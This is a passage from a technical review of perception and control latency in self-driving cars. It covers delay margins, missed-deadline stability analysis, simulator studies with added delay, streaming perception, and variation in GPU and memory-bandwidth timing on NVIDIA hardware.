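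Other designs use a model of the car to compensate for the delay. Košecká and colleagues combined gyroscope readings with a vehicle model to estimate the car's current position from old images. In *Lateral Vehicle Control Using Finite Spectrum Assignment*, Voros and Varszegi (2018) calculate the car's state from an internal model. Both methods depend on how well the model fits the car, and the fit changes with load, tyres and road surface.

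### Following another car

Delay affects speed control in the same way. Suppose a car tries to stay h seconds behind the car in front, and sets its speed to the measured gap divided by h. If y is the speed difference between the two cars and the front car holds a steady speed, then

y'(t) = −y(t − L)/h

This is the lane-keeping equation with k = 1/h, so the following car is stable if the time gap h is greater than 2L/π. With L = 0.3 seconds, a gap of 0.19 seconds would be enough for stability. It would still be unsafe, because the follower needs a gap of at least L, or 0.3 seconds, even when both cars brake equally hard.

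A line of cars needs even larger gaps. When the first car slows slightly, each follower should slow by no more than the car ahead of it, or the disturbance grows along the line until someone has to brake hard. In this model, that requires the time gap h to be at least twice the latency L. With L = 0.3 seconds, the minimum gap is 0.6 seconds, and every further 100 ms of latency adds 0.2 seconds, or 6 m at 30 m/s. L must also include the delay in the engine and brakes.

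Cars can shorten this delay by exchanging speed and acceleration by radio. *Cross-Layer Design of Automotive Systems* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes a case study in which the following car must be able to stop even if the leader brakes as hard as it can. Its ability to stop depends heavily on the communication delay, so the paper's method derives a joint limit on delay and distance. Engineers can then divide the permitted delay among the tasks and messages.

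### What to do after a missed deadline

The delay margin applies to a constant delay, but some results arrive late or not at all. Yano and Azumi accept that rare deadline misses can't be ruled out in driving software. In *Control-System Stability Under Consecutive Deadline Misses Constraints* (2020), a study with engineers at Bosch, Maggio, Hamann and colleagues explain that many manufacturers aim to keep processors more than 80% busy to save money. These manufacturers plan for average running times plus a safety margin, so a short overload can cause several misses in a row.

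As before, an (m, K) rule allows at most m misses in K runs, although some papers use m for the minimum number of deadlines met. A car's stability under such a rule depends on two design choices.

When a control job misses its deadline, the system needs a rule for which command to apply and a rule for what to do with the late job. The controller can hold the last command or set the command to zero. The computer can kill the late job and start a new one with new measurements, or it can let the late job finish and skip the next one, in which case the eventual command relies on old measurements. It can also queue the next job behind the late one.

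Suppose the simple lane-keeping car has k = 5 per second and T = 100 ms, and that computing normally takes a negligible part of the period. Each on-time command then halves the offset in one period. If the next deadlines are missed and the car holds its command, it keeps moving sideways at the same speed. The car starts 40 cm to the left, and the table shows its position when the next on-time command takes over, assuming that the computer kills late jobs.

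| Consecutive misses | Position if held | Position if zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 cm left | 20 cm left |
| 1 | Centre | 20 cm left |
| 2 | 20 cm right | 20 cm left |
| 3 | 40 cm right | 20 cm left |
| 4 | 60 cm right | 20 cm left |

If the controller holds its last command when a deadline is missed, up to two consecutive misses do no lasting harm, because the offset at least halves from one on-time command to the next. If three misses follow every on-time command, the car swings between 40 cm left and 40 cm right indefinitely. With four, each swing is 1.5 times as large as the one before.

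Stability also depends on the length of the window. A (4, 5) rule allows four misses after every on-time command, so the car can become unstable. Under a (4, 6) rule, at least two on-time commands must follow each run of four misses. The first starts a new correction and halves the offset before any further miss. The overall factor is then 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the swings shrink and the car is stable.

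Zeroing looks better here because the model car stays where it is when it gets no command. On a real bend, zero steering would send the car straight ahead.

### Testing every permitted pattern

A real car's state includes its offset, heading, rate of turn and last command, so the single factors in the example become matrices. One matrix describes how the state changes over a period with an on-time command, and another describes a period with a miss. The effect of a sequence of periods is the product of their matrices. The order matters, and two matrices that are each stable on their own can produce growing swings when combined, so testing a few plausible patterns of misses is not enough to show that the car is stable.

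The joint spectral radius covers every permitted sequence. It is the highest average growth per step that any of them can sustain in the long run, and the system is stable exactly when it is below 1. Maggio and colleagues count each run of up to n misses followed by an on-time command as one step. In the example above, with holding, the joint spectral radius is 0.5 for up to two consecutive misses, 1 for up to three and 1.5 for up to four. For larger systems, no general method can always decide whether the value is below 1, but software can usually calculate close upper and lower bounds, and an upper bound below 1 proves stability.

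Maggio and colleagues applied this test to the motor in an electric power-steering system. Its controller runs every 10 microseconds and regulates the motor's currents. They also tested an artificial system that is unstable without control and whose controller runs every 10 ms. The table shows how many consecutive deadlines each system can miss and provably remain stable.

| Command after a miss | Late job | Steering motor | Unstable test system |
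|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Kill | Any number | 1 |
| Zero | Continue | 17 | 1 |
| Zero | Queue | 1 | 1 |
| Hold | Kill | 2 | 5 |
| Hold | Continue | 1 | 2 |
| Hold | Queue | 0 | 0 |

The motor is stable without any control, so setting its voltage command to zero does little harm, while holding an outdated command can destabilise it. For the unstable system, holding the old command works better than zeroing it if the computer kills the late job or lets it continue. A rule such as "tolerate two misses" is therefore of little use unless it specifies the system and how it handles a miss. The 17 misses last only 170 microseconds, in a loop 10,000 times faster than a typical perception cycle, so they can't be converted into a number of camera frames.

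Killing the late job gives the best result in several rows, but it is hard to do because the job may already have changed some of the controller's stored values, and the computer would have to undo those changes. Seidel, Maggio and Allgöwer (2026), in *A Controller Synthesis Framework for Weakly-Hard Control Systems*, point out that common operating systems don't offer this as standard, yet most design methods assume it. Those methods grew out of research on lost network messages, which never arrive at all. Seidel and colleagues instead design controllers for late jobs that keep running, with a known limit on misses. On a rotating pendulum, these controllers clearly outperformed ones designed without misses in mind.

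In *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021), Vreman, Pazzaglia and colleagues extended the test from runs of consecutive misses to any (m, K) rule. They proved that a system that is stable under one rule is also stable under any tighter rule. In their example, an industrial process with a control period of half a second, they could prove stability for one miss in three however the system handled the miss. For one miss in two, they could prove it only if the late job continued running.

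A single (m, K) rule can be too coarse for intermittent overloads. Gaukler, Rheinfels and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence Rate Abstractions for Weakly-Hard Real-Time Control*, describe a system that normally misses one run in ten, with rare, short bursts of four in ten. The system stays stable, but a permanent rate of four in ten would make it unstable, so a fixed rule loose enough to allow the bursts can't be used to prove it safe. They instead track the damage from missed runs with a counter that rises during bursts and falls afterwards. Updating the counter takes little enough computation to do while the system runs.

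A controller can perform better if it is allowed to miss some deadlines. In the pendulum experiment in *Cross-Layer Design of Automotive Systems*, the controller needed a period of at least 210 ms to meet every deadline, close to the 225 ms at which performance began to deteriorate. It performed best at 132 ms, even though it could then miss up to five deadlines in twenty. This suggests that running a car's perception slowly enough to meet every deadline may give worse control than running it faster and missing a few.

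### Stable is not the same as safe

Stability means that the effects of a disturbance eventually die away, but it doesn't limit how far the car strays in the meantime. Under the (4, 6) rule in the lane-keeping example, a car that starts 50 cm left of the lane centre can reach 75 cm right of it. A 1.9 m wide car centred in a 3.5 m lane has 80 cm to spare on each side, so it would come within 5 cm of the line while meeting every condition for stability.

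Vreman, Cervin and Maggio (2021) make this point about bursts of missed deadlines, and argue that engineers should also examine how a system performs while it recovers. *Leveraging Weakly-hard Constraints for Improving System Fault Tolerance* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) does this by counting the control periods needed to bring a disturbance below a set threshold. In *A Formal Approach towards Safe and Stable Schedule Synthesis*, Banerjee, Duggirala and colleagues require stability and also limit how far the system may deviate from its behaviour when no deadlines are missed. They tested their method on 15 benchmark systems from the car industry and found that schedules chosen only for small deviations could be unstable. Their deviation limit is closer to what a driver would call safe, if engineers derive it from the width of the lane.

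Most of these theorems also assume linear behaviour, in which twice the steering produces twice the response. This is reasonable for gentle lane keeping at a steady speed. In an emergency swerve or on ice, the tyres reach the limit of their grip and more steering no longer helps. Gaukler and colleagues extend their approach to nonlinear systems, but only sketch part of the proof.

The theorems assume that a late measurement was correct when it was taken, which is a bigger problem for neural networks because they can deliver a wrong lane position on time. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) adds a model of perception errors to the stability analysis and tests it on adaptive cruise control. The result depends on how accurate the error model is, and a network's errors on unfamiliar roads are hard to predict.

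Finally, a latency that keeps steering stable can still be too long to avoid a collision. With 0.3 seconds of latency, the slower lane-keeping controller above is well within its delay margin of 0.52 seconds. But if the same car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian appears 15 m ahead, it must start braking within 0.21 seconds to stop in time.

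## Driving simulations with added delay

The stopping and stability bounds each come from a simple model of one manoeuvre. On a real route, a car has to keep its lane, brake for other road users and obey traffic lights using the same late images, and its network makes some mistakes that delay doesn't cause. In a simulator, researchers can have a network drive a whole route with a known added delay and count the crashes.

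Most of these studies use CARLA, an open-source simulator of streets and traffic. The usual driving benchmarks run it in synchronous mode, where simulated time stops while the network computes, so latency does not lower the score. *SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists a model that takes 2.5 seconds per decision and scores 79.3 on the Bench2Drive benchmark, almost as high as the 80.3 of the paper's own system, which takes 0.11 seconds. A real car at 50 km/h would travel 35 m in 2.5 seconds.

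### A camera-to-control network with up to 200 ms of delay

Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff*, tested a single-camera network that outputs driving commands directly. They adapted a published network to accept images at full size or at 75% of full width and height. The smaller images have 56% as many pixels and take correspondingly less computation.

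The network drove two routes in each of two simulated towns, at three levels of traffic ranging from empty streets to 20 cars and about 27 pedestrians. Weng and Yun ran each combination once, for 12 runs per setting. They added delay by keeping the previous command in force for a fixed time after the network computed a new one.

With delays of up to 100 ms, the car completed 92 to 100% of routes, depending on the image size and the version of the network, and collided in 0 to 25% of runs. At 200 ms it completed 0 to 8% and collided in 83 to 100%. Weng and Yun describe a "cliff" at about 150 ms.

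They also tested a car that switches image size as it drives. It uses small images by default, switches to full size within 5 m of a traffic light, and switches back once it is more than 15 m away. The table compares it with cars that use one size throughout.

| Image size | Delay | Routes completed (of 12) | Runs with a collision | Lane crossings per route | Red lights run, in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
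| Small | 50 ms | 12 | 2 | 6.7 | 42 |
| Switching | 50 ms, or 100 ms near lights | 12 | 0 | 5.5 | 15 |
| Full | 100 ms | 11 | 1 | 9.8 | 14 |
| Small | 100 ms | 12 | 3 | 11.3 | 43 |
| Switching | 100 ms, or 150 ms near lights | 12 | 0 | 10.8 | 17 |
| Full | 150 ms | 11 | 7 | 66.5 | 18 |

Small images make the car faster to respond but worse at detecting traffic lights, which cover few pixels. The fastest setting was therefore not the safest, as Gog and colleagues also found with D3.

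The last row shows that, with full-size images, driving got worse before the number of completed routes collapsed. The car completed 11 of 12 routes at both 100 and 150 ms, but at 150 ms it had collisions in seven runs instead of one and nearly seven times as many lane crossings. The collapse in completed routes came somewhere between 150 and 200 ms.

The switching car completed every route even though its delay sometimes reached 150 ms. This is consistent with the cliff, because the longer delay applied only near traffic lights, where cars tend to be slow or stationary. The result suggests that the same delay is more dangerous on some parts of a route than on others. The absence of collisions in 12 runs is weaker evidence, since a car that collides in one run out of five would still have about a 7% chance of avoiding a collision in all 12.

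A bigger problem with the 150 ms figure is that, from 100 ms upwards, Weng and Yun lengthened the interval between commands to match the delay. At 150 ms, each command is based on an image that is 150 ms old when the command takes effect and 300 ms old when the next one replaces it, an average of 225 ms. A pipelined computer with the same latency but a new command every 50 ms would reduce that average to 175 ms. Some of the decline in driving performance may therefore come from low throughput. Only the runs at 0 and 50 ms, which both had a command every 50 ms, isolate the effect of latency, and the car coped with both delays.

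This design matches a car that runs one network on one processor and finishes each image before starting the next. But the network had learned to give the command that suits the moment the image was taken, without any training to allow for a delay. The 150 ms limit applies to this network, and a network trained on delayed images might tolerate more.

### Latency without a lower frame rate

Network delay makes images arrive late but doesn't make them less frequent. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) had a remote computer keep a simulated car in its lane at 30 km/h. The computer used conventional image processing, and there was no traffic. They delayed the video, either alone or together with the returning commands, and made 30 runs per setting. The first three columns give approximate median delays, including the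 connection's own delay.

| Video delay | Command delay | Sum | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 ms | 9 ms | 71 ms | 100% |
| 136 ms | 9 ms | 145 ms | 93% |
| 211 ms | 9 ms | 220 ms | 50% |
| 287 ms | 9 ms | 296 ms | 37% |
| 211 ms | 83 ms | 294 ms | 30% |
| 287 ms | 108 ms | 395 ms | 10% |

Khalil and Kwon put the transition between 150 and 225 ms of added delay, which excludes the connection's own 71 ms. Half the runs had already failed at a total delay of 220 ms. The fourth and fifth rows have almost the same total delay, split differently between video and commands, and similar completion rates (11 and 9 runs out of 30). Control theory predicts this, since the delay margin applies to the total delay around the loop.

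The car steered imprecisely even with no added delay, and its distance from the reference path reached 2.3 m at the 95th percentile. A better controller might have tolerated more delay before failing.

The effect of delay also depends on speed. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* tested a simulated twin of its miniature car with images up to 300 ms old. The simulated car never left its route, but its average error on the most difficult route grew from 2.5 cm to 11 or 12 cm. At 0.15 m/s, the car covers only 4.5 cm in 300 ms. Scaled up to the wheelbase of a normal car, its speed would be about 6 km/h.

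### Routes with hazards

Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 m, with situations such as another car cutting in or emergency braking. Wang and colleagues ran each route three times at each of four delays. The driving score rises with progress along the route and falls with violations.

| Added delay | Driving score | Successful runs (of 660) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.3 | 372 |
| 100 ms | 75.6 | 344 |
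| 500 ms | 50.2 | 110 |
| 1,000 ms | 11.3 | 6 |

The system makes ten decisions a second in both of the first two rows, so the 28 runs lost between them are a fairly clean measure of the effect of 100 ms of latency. In the later rows, the interval between decisions also grows with the delay, as in Weng and Yun's tests, so those rows don't isolate the effect of latency. The results neither confirm nor rule out a sharp drop in performance near 150 ms, because there are no measurements between 100 and 500 ms.

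The test also makes the longer delays harsher than necessary, because it holds the steering, throttle and brakes fixed during each delay even though the network plans a four-second trajectory. A car that kept following that trajectory using fresh odometry would probably stay in its lane much better.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm*, used the same routes and found no sudden drop in driving score as the frame rate fell. They ran UniAD, a driving network that outputs trajectories, at fixed rates from 1 to 30 frames a second. Its score rose from 32.9 at 1 frame a second to 40.6 at 24, then levelled off. But it fell by almost two points between 3 and 5 frames a second, so small differences mean little.

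Surprisingly, a car that decides once a second does nearly as well as one that decides 24 times a second. One possible reason is that UniAD fails many of these routes at any inference speed, so added latency can cause fewer further failures. The test method may also contribute. It repeats a command for as many simulation steps as the inference would take, but the description doesn't make clear whether a new command takes effect at once or only after its inference time has passed. If it takes effect at once, the test lowers the frame rate but adds little latency.

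The same study also replaced the fixed rates with each network's measured inference time for each frame. UniAD then averaged 2.3 frames a second and scored 30.7, lower than at any fixed rate. Its slowest frames came when it predicted a possible collision, because only then does it run a collision-avoidance step that takes over 150 ms. Removing the module that triggers this step raised the score by 17%. VAD, a faster network, averaged 9.5 frames a second but still lost a quarter of its usual benchmark score. Ji and colleagues attribute this loss to VAD's faster driving.

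### Comparing the thresholds

| Study | Task | Output | Fewer decisions as delay grows? | Where driving fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and Yun | Town routes with traffic | Direct commands | Yes, from 100 ms | Many collisions at 150 ms, few routes completed at 200 ms |
| Khalil and Kwon | Lane keeping at 30 km/h | Direct commands | No | Half of runs at 220 ms in total |
| Miniature car | Lane following at 0.15 m/s | Direct commands | No | No failure up to 300 ms |
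| Wang and colleagues | Short routes with hazards | Trajectory, but commands held during the delay | Yes, above 100 ms | Between 100 and 500 ms |
| Ji and colleagues | Short routes with hazards | Trajectory | Yes | Gradual decline, no cliff |

The two studies of full-size cars that steer by direct commands agree quite well. Half of Khalil and Kwon's runs failed at a delay of 220 ms, and collisions in Weng and Yun's study rose sharply when the images were 225 ms old on average. The studies used different roads and controllers, so the close match is partly luck. Both results suggest that such a car, at town speeds and without compensation for delay, becomes unreliable at a delay of around 200 ms.

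At very low speeds, a car can tolerate far longer delays. In *DrivingBench* (2026), general-purpose AI models drive a real Toyota Corolla by issuing movement commands that expire after a set time. The median time to the next command was 4.9 seconds for the fastest model, OpenAI's Astra, and 22.2 seconds for Anthropic's Fable. Astra's car typically moved about 4 m between the last image the model received and its next command, while Fable's driving was stop-and-go. Expiring commands limit how far the car travels on old information, but stopping slowed the steering. The wheels took a median of 4.0 seconds to complete 90% of a steering change from rest, compared with 1.9 seconds when the car was rolling.

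### Streaming accuracy

Closed-loop tests show that late perception causes crashes, but they don't measure how inaccurate the car's perception of the road was. Researchers usually measure a detector's accuracy by comparing its output with the image it processed, regardless of how long the processing took. In *Towards Streaming Perception*, Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020) proposed comparing the output with the state of the world at the moment the car needs the output.

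Streaming accuracy compares the known object positions yᵢ at each time tᵢ with the latest output the detector had finished before tᵢ. If the detector has not finished a new output since the last comparison, the metric uses the previous one again. A slow detector loses points even if it described the original image perfectly, because the objects have moved since then.

Li and colleagues tested this on 30 Hz video from two US cities, using average precision, a score out of 100 for finding objects and drawing boxes around them. In their main comparison, the score fell from 38.0 under the usual method to 6.2 under streaming conditions. Better scheduling, together with tracking objects and forecasting their movement, raised it to 17.8. Simulating unlimited GPUs raised it only to 20.3, because extra processors add throughput without reducing latency.

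Part of the improvement came from letting the processor wait for a new frame. Suppose a frame arrives every 33 ms, inference takes 50 ms, and the processor becomes free halfway between two frames. If it starts at once, the newest frame is already 17 ms old and will be 67 ms old when the result is ready. If it waits for the next frame, that frame will be 50 ms old when the result is ready.

These scores date from 2020 and are of little use for judging current detectors. The method is still useful, but it uses recorded video, where a late detection can't cause a crash. It also penalizes a misplaced box around a parked car as much as one around a child in the road.

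### Networks that predict ahead

To compensate for a 50 ms delay, a network can be trained to predict what the road will look like 50 ms later. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) trained a detector to predict object positions in the next frame, which works as long as inference finishes within one frame. *DaDe* (2022) points out that such a detector has no suitable prediction when inference takes longer. Later methods, which *4DSegStreamer* (2025) reviews, choose how far ahead to predict based on the actual delay.

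In *Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on a Jetson AGX Orin, where their camera-based detector processed about two frames a second. At that rate, each result is half a second old when it arrives and up to a second old before the next one replaces it. Their network predicts a path for each object, and the software uses the predicted position for whatever time it needs. The table gives mean average precision, a score out of 100 averaged over object types.

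| Method | Streaming score |
|---|---|
| Reuse the last result | 30.4 |
| Predict one fixed time ahead | 31.4 |
| Move each object at its estimated velocity | 33.1 |
| Speed up the network to 3.4 frames a second | 33.4 |
| Predict a path for each object | 35.3 |

Predicting paths helped more than using a faster network. Simple extrapolation at constant velocity helped almost as much as the faster network and required very little computation. A developer could also combine a faster network with prediction, but the table doesn't include results for that combination.

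At shorter delays, the loss is smaller but falls mostly on fast-moving objects. *Bend the Clock* (Sen, Cottereau and colleagues, 2026) studied event cameras, which report changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures. On driving recordings, a 33 ms delay lowered a detector's average precision from 47.4 to 43.2. The loss was 0.5 points for the third of objects that moved least relative to their size in the image, and 10.1 points for the third that moved most. Training the detector to predict 33 ms ahead recovered 72% of the overall loss and added less than 1 ms of computation. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements, recovered 56% without retraining.

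Wang and colleagues apply prediction to much longer delays. Their large network takes 0.94 seconds to interpret the scene and starts a new update every second. An update may therefore still be in use 1.94 seconds after its last image, so they trained the network to predict the next two seconds. A small, fast network combines this forecast with current camera images ten times a second. In a similar set-up on recorded drives, training the large network to look one or four seconds ahead gave worse plans than training it to look two seconds ahead.

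Without the current images, the success rate in emergency-braking scenarios fell from 88% to 62%. The test somewhat exaggerates their importance, because the network had learned to rely on them and could not adapt to their removal. But no forecast can include a pedestrian who was hidden when the old images were taken. Prediction can make up for latency when a visible car keeps moving predictably, but the response to a sudden event still depends on how soon the car can process a new image and brake.

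### Delays that simulators leave out

Simulation is good for isolating the effect of delay because researchers can repeat the same route with the same network and change only the delay. They can also test delays that cause crashes without harming anyone. Comparisons between delays are more reliable than absolute delay thresholds, which depend on the simulated traffic and on how well the network drives without added delay.

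Most of the experiments also use a constant delay, but real latency varies. Ji and colleagues' results suggest that this variation matters a good deal when the slow frames occur at dangerous moments. Weng and Yun say that jitter and timing on real hardware are open questions for their method.

Simulating only inference delay can also leave out other sources of latency. Huang and colleagues set a 1.2-second deadline for planning on a real test vehicle. With the car parked, the median inference time of DriveVA, the highest-scoring model they tested, was within the deadline. But over four drives and 622 plans, its 95th-percentile end-to-end latency exceeded the deadline because images took time to reach the network and finished plans took time to reach the controller.

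## Why inference time varies: changing workloads and shared memory

The simulations mostly add the same delay to every frame, but on a real computer the same network can take twice as long on one image as on the next. *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and Shi, 2022) measured this variation on hardware of that time, mostly a Jetson AGX Xavier. The last column of the table shows the difference between each network's slowest and fastest run.

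| Network | Task | Average | Slowest minus fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeplabv3 | Labelling every pixel (segmentation) | 149 ms | 19 ms |
| YOLOv3 | Object detection | 173 ms | 57 ms |
| SSD MobileNetv2 | Object detection | 144 ms | 70 ms |
| Faster R-CNN | Object detection | 413 ms | 128 ms |
| PINet | Lane detection | 127 ms | 263 ms |
| LaneNet | Lane detection | 82 ms | 282 ms |

LaneNet has the lowest average inference time but the widest spread. It took less than 160 ms in over 95% of runs, but 340 ms in the slowest. A 340 ms deadline reserves about 180 ms that most frames don't need, but with a 160 ms deadline, up to one frame in twenty is late.

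Current chips run these networks much faster, so the averages are mainly of historical interest, but the causes of the variation still apply. The researchers had locked the clock speeds, so heat did not contribute to the variation they measured.

### Work that depends on the scene

The first stage of Faster R-CNN proposes regions of the image that may contain an object, and the second examines each region, so a busy street takes more work than an empty one. Liu, Wang and Shi found a correlation of 0.98 between the number of objects it detected and the time it spent on post-processing, which turns raw network output into a list of objects. For YOLOv3, which produces a fixed number of boxes in a single stage, the correlation was 0.43.

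Inference times vary most for lane detectors because they first mark every pixel that might belong to a lane and then group the pixels into lines. The grouping runs on the CPU, so a faster GPU doesn't reduce the variation. PINet's times varied less on an Intel server with no GPU than on the Jetson boards, which had weaker CPUs.

Many detectors must also remove duplicates, since they often draw several boxes around one car. The usual method, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes the boxes that overlap it strongly, and repeats with the boxes that remain. In the worst case it compares every pair, which takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and 499,500 for 1,000. Tracking has a similar problem, because matching 20 detections to 20 known objects involves 400 possible pairs, and matching 100 to 100 involves 10,000.

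Bad weather can shorten a network's inference time. When Liu, Wang and Shi added artificial rain to recorded images, PINet's average time fell from 229 ms in dry conditions to 190 ms in the heaviest rain, because the rain hid lane markings and left fewer candidate pixels to group. A short inference time can therefore be a sign that the network is missing things it should detect.

Driving models that write text have added another source of variation. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduces Alpamayo 2 Edge, which can write a short explanation of the situation before it outputs a trajectory. It does so only when needed, which saves time in routine driving but makes difficult frames slower than routine ones. UniAD was also slower on difficult frames in Ji and colleagues' simulations.

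Developers can limit this variation by capping the number of proposals, tracked objects or words. The cap shortens the longest run, but the software has to leave something out in a crowded scene. If it ranks candidates by confidence alone, it may drop a half-hidden pedestrian and keep a parked car.

### Several networks on one GPU

A car usually runs several networks on the same images, and they compete for the GPU. In the 2022 tests, the standard deviation of YOLOv3's inference time was 2% of the average when it ran alone and about 15% when it shared the board with another network. Changing the CPU's scheduling policy made little difference, except that deadline-based scheduling made inference times vary more. The CPU scheduler decides which program may submit work next, but it can't interrupt work that the GPU has already started.

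The detection task that Zhu and colleagues studied consists of 323 kernels, so small waits add up. If another network's 0.2 ms kernel ran before each of them, the task would take about 65 ms longer.

Waiting in queues can delay frames more than the GPU does. In *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception*, Liu, Shin and colleagues (2026) ran an object detector, a lane detector and a segmentation network on a shared computer (a "multi-tenant" setup), with a fusion program combining their results. Even when each network had its own GPU, many frames were already 10 to 15 frames out of date when processing began, which is a third to half a second at 30 frames a second.

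In the main experiment, the three networks shared one server GPU, an NVIDIA A10G, and received 2,629 frames at 30 per second. Without coordination, the slowest network finished 227 frames, so the fusion program could produce only 227 fused results. The average delay from image to fused result was 1,989 ms. At about 2.6 results a second, that delay means roughly five frames were in progress or waiting at any time.

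The PP-DNN system reduces the delay by skipping outdated frames, selecting the frames and image regions that matter most, and predicting results for the frames it skips. The table shows the effect of adding these measures.

| Set-up | Fused results | Shortest and longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 227 | 432 and 2,072 ms |
| Skip outdated frames | 212 | 363 and 797 ms |
| Skip outdated frames and predict results | 1,925 | 54 and 538 ms |
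| Full PP-DNN | 1,642 | 59 and 666 ms |

Skipping outdated frames cut the longest delay by more than half and lost only 15 fused results. It is also the simplest of the measures, and a developer could probably add it to most existing systems.

In the full system, the segmentation network processed only 322 frames, so at least 80% of the 1,642 fused results used a predicted segmentation. The large rise in fused results is therefore a smaller improvement than it appears. Prediction works worst when the scene changes suddenly. In a separate test at 5 frames a second, the system missed the most objects during sharp steering and when pedestrians walked close by.

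With the full system, the average delay was 349 ms, which is still longer than the 200 ms budget Liu, Shin and colleagues use as an example, and an embedded GPU would probably be slower. The fusion program also treats results as simultaneous if their timestamps are less than 300 ms apart, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 m in that time. The paper reports a 99th-percentile delay of 815 ms for the uncoordinated system, which is hard to reconcile with the reported average of 1,989 ms, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

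### How CPU traffic delays the GPU

On a chip with shared memory, a network can slow down even when it has the GPU to itself. Suppose the GPU is running a detector while the CPU updates a map of nearby obstacles:

1. The GPU needs the next layer's weights, the numbers the network learned in training. They are usually too large to stay in its small on-chip cache, so it requests them from main memory.
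2. The requests join a queue at the memory controller, together with requests from the CPU and the camera hardware. All of them share the same limited bandwidth.
3. Each section of a memory chip can have only one row of data open at a time. If a CPU request needs another row, the controller closes the GPU's row and must reopen it for the next GPU request. Switching between reading and writing takes time as well.
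4. The GPU hides short waits by working on other data that has already arrived. When that runs out, its arithmetic units stand idle.
5. The layer finishes late, so the next layer starts late, and the delay accumulates over the whole network.

Older experiments found large slowdowns when programs competed for shared memory. *Protecting real-time GPU kernels on integrated CPU-GPU SoC platforms* (Ali and Yun, 2018) found slowdowns of more than 250% for GPU kernels when memory-hungry programs ran on the CPU. *DeepPicar* (Bechtel and colleagues, 2018) ran a small steering network on a CPU and found that it took up to 11.6 times as long when programs ran on the other cores. Both studies used programs designed to put heavy pressure on memory, so their results are closer to worst cases than to typical driving.

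On newer hardware, work on the GPU can slow down tasks on the CPU. In *Ripple*, Zhang and Ma (2026) studied NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer. It isn't a car computer, but its shared memory matches that of Jetson Thor, NVIDIA's current robotics module, in size (128 GB) and speed (273 GB per second). While a language model ran on the GPU, robotics tasks on the CPU took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long. The same test showed no slowdown on a server whose GPU has its own memory.

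In a test of whether memory was the cause, the average time for a single CPU read rose from 126 to 284 nanoseconds when the GPU was reading heavily, although the CPU's cache worked as well as before. The GPU can have thousands of requests waiting at once, so the CPU's few requests get a small share of the memory bandwidth. One CPU thread that could read 30 GB per second alone read only 6.6 GB per second while the language model was running.

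A slow CPU also delays perception, because the CPU prepares the images, launches the GPU's kernels and does much of the post-processing. Protecting only the GPU's memory bandwidth may therefore not make the whole pipeline faster.

### How long it takes to read a large network once

For large networks, memory bandwidth sets a minimum inference time. Alpamayo 2 Edge has a reasoning network with 2 billion parameters. At 16 bits (2 bytes) each, its weights take up 4 GB, far more than any on-chip cache can hold. The GPU therefore has to read them from memory at least once per run:

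minimum time = size of the weights / bandwidth = 4 GB / 273 GB/s = 14.7 ms

The model runs on DRIVE AGX Thor, NVIDIA's car computer. The estimate assumes that it has the same bandwidth as Jetson Thor.

No program reaches the full specified bandwidth. Zhang and Ma measured 205 to 220 GB per second for a language model on the DGX Spark. Their three CPU tasks used 18.7 GB per second on average, with short peaks of about 65 GB per second. The table shows how long one pass through the weights would take if all the bandwidth used by the CPU were subtracted from the GPU's.

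| Situation | Left for the GPU | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified bandwidth | 273 GB/s | 14.7 ms | 7.3 ms |
| Realistic bandwidth, CPU idle | 220 GB/s | 18.2 ms | 9.1 ms |
| CPU tasks at their average | 201 GB/s | 19.9 ms | 9.9 ms |
| CPU tasks at their peak throughout | 155 GB/s | 25.8 ms | 12.9 ms |
| The same peak, with many writes | 125 GB/s | 32.0 ms | 16.0 ms |

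The last row uses 190 GB per second, the lowest combined bandwidth that Zhang and Ma measured, which occurred when the CPU was copying data. The last two rows are pessimistic for this chip because the peaks last only about a millisecond and the GPU usually wins the competition for bandwidth.

A single pass through a language model fits easily into a 100 ms cycle, but generating text takes many passes because the model normally reads all its weights again for each token (a word or part of a word). With 16-bit weights, a 20-token explanation would therefore take at least 293 ms, even at the full specified memory bandwidth.

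Alpamayo 2 Edge reduces this with a small draft network that predicts several tokens ahead. In designs of this kind, the large network checks the predictions in a single pass, so the time saved depends on how many are correct. An AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's page lists a latency of 160 to 190 ms from camera pixels to trajectory, during which the chip could read the 16-bit weights at most 11 to 13 times.

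### How much fits in memory

Memory also has to hold everything that may need to run at short notice. The table compares three generations of NVIDIA robotics modules, which are closely related to the company's car computers.

| Module | Memory | Bandwidth | Time to read all of it once | Most it can read in 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Xavier | 32 GB | 137 GB/s | 0.23 s | 14 GB |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 64 GB | 205 GB/s | 0.31 s | 21 GB |
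| Jetson Thor | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 0.47 s | 27 GB |

Memory size has quadrupled over these generations while bandwidth has only doubled. A network that filled Thor's memory and used all its weights on every run could run at most about twice a second. In a 10 Hz system, all programs together can move at most about 27 GB per cycle, a fifth of the memory's capacity.

The spare memory capacity is still useful for networks that run only occasionally. A backup planner, for example, may need to take over within one cycle, so its weights have to stay in memory. Loading 4 GB of weights from storage at 2 GB per second would take two seconds.

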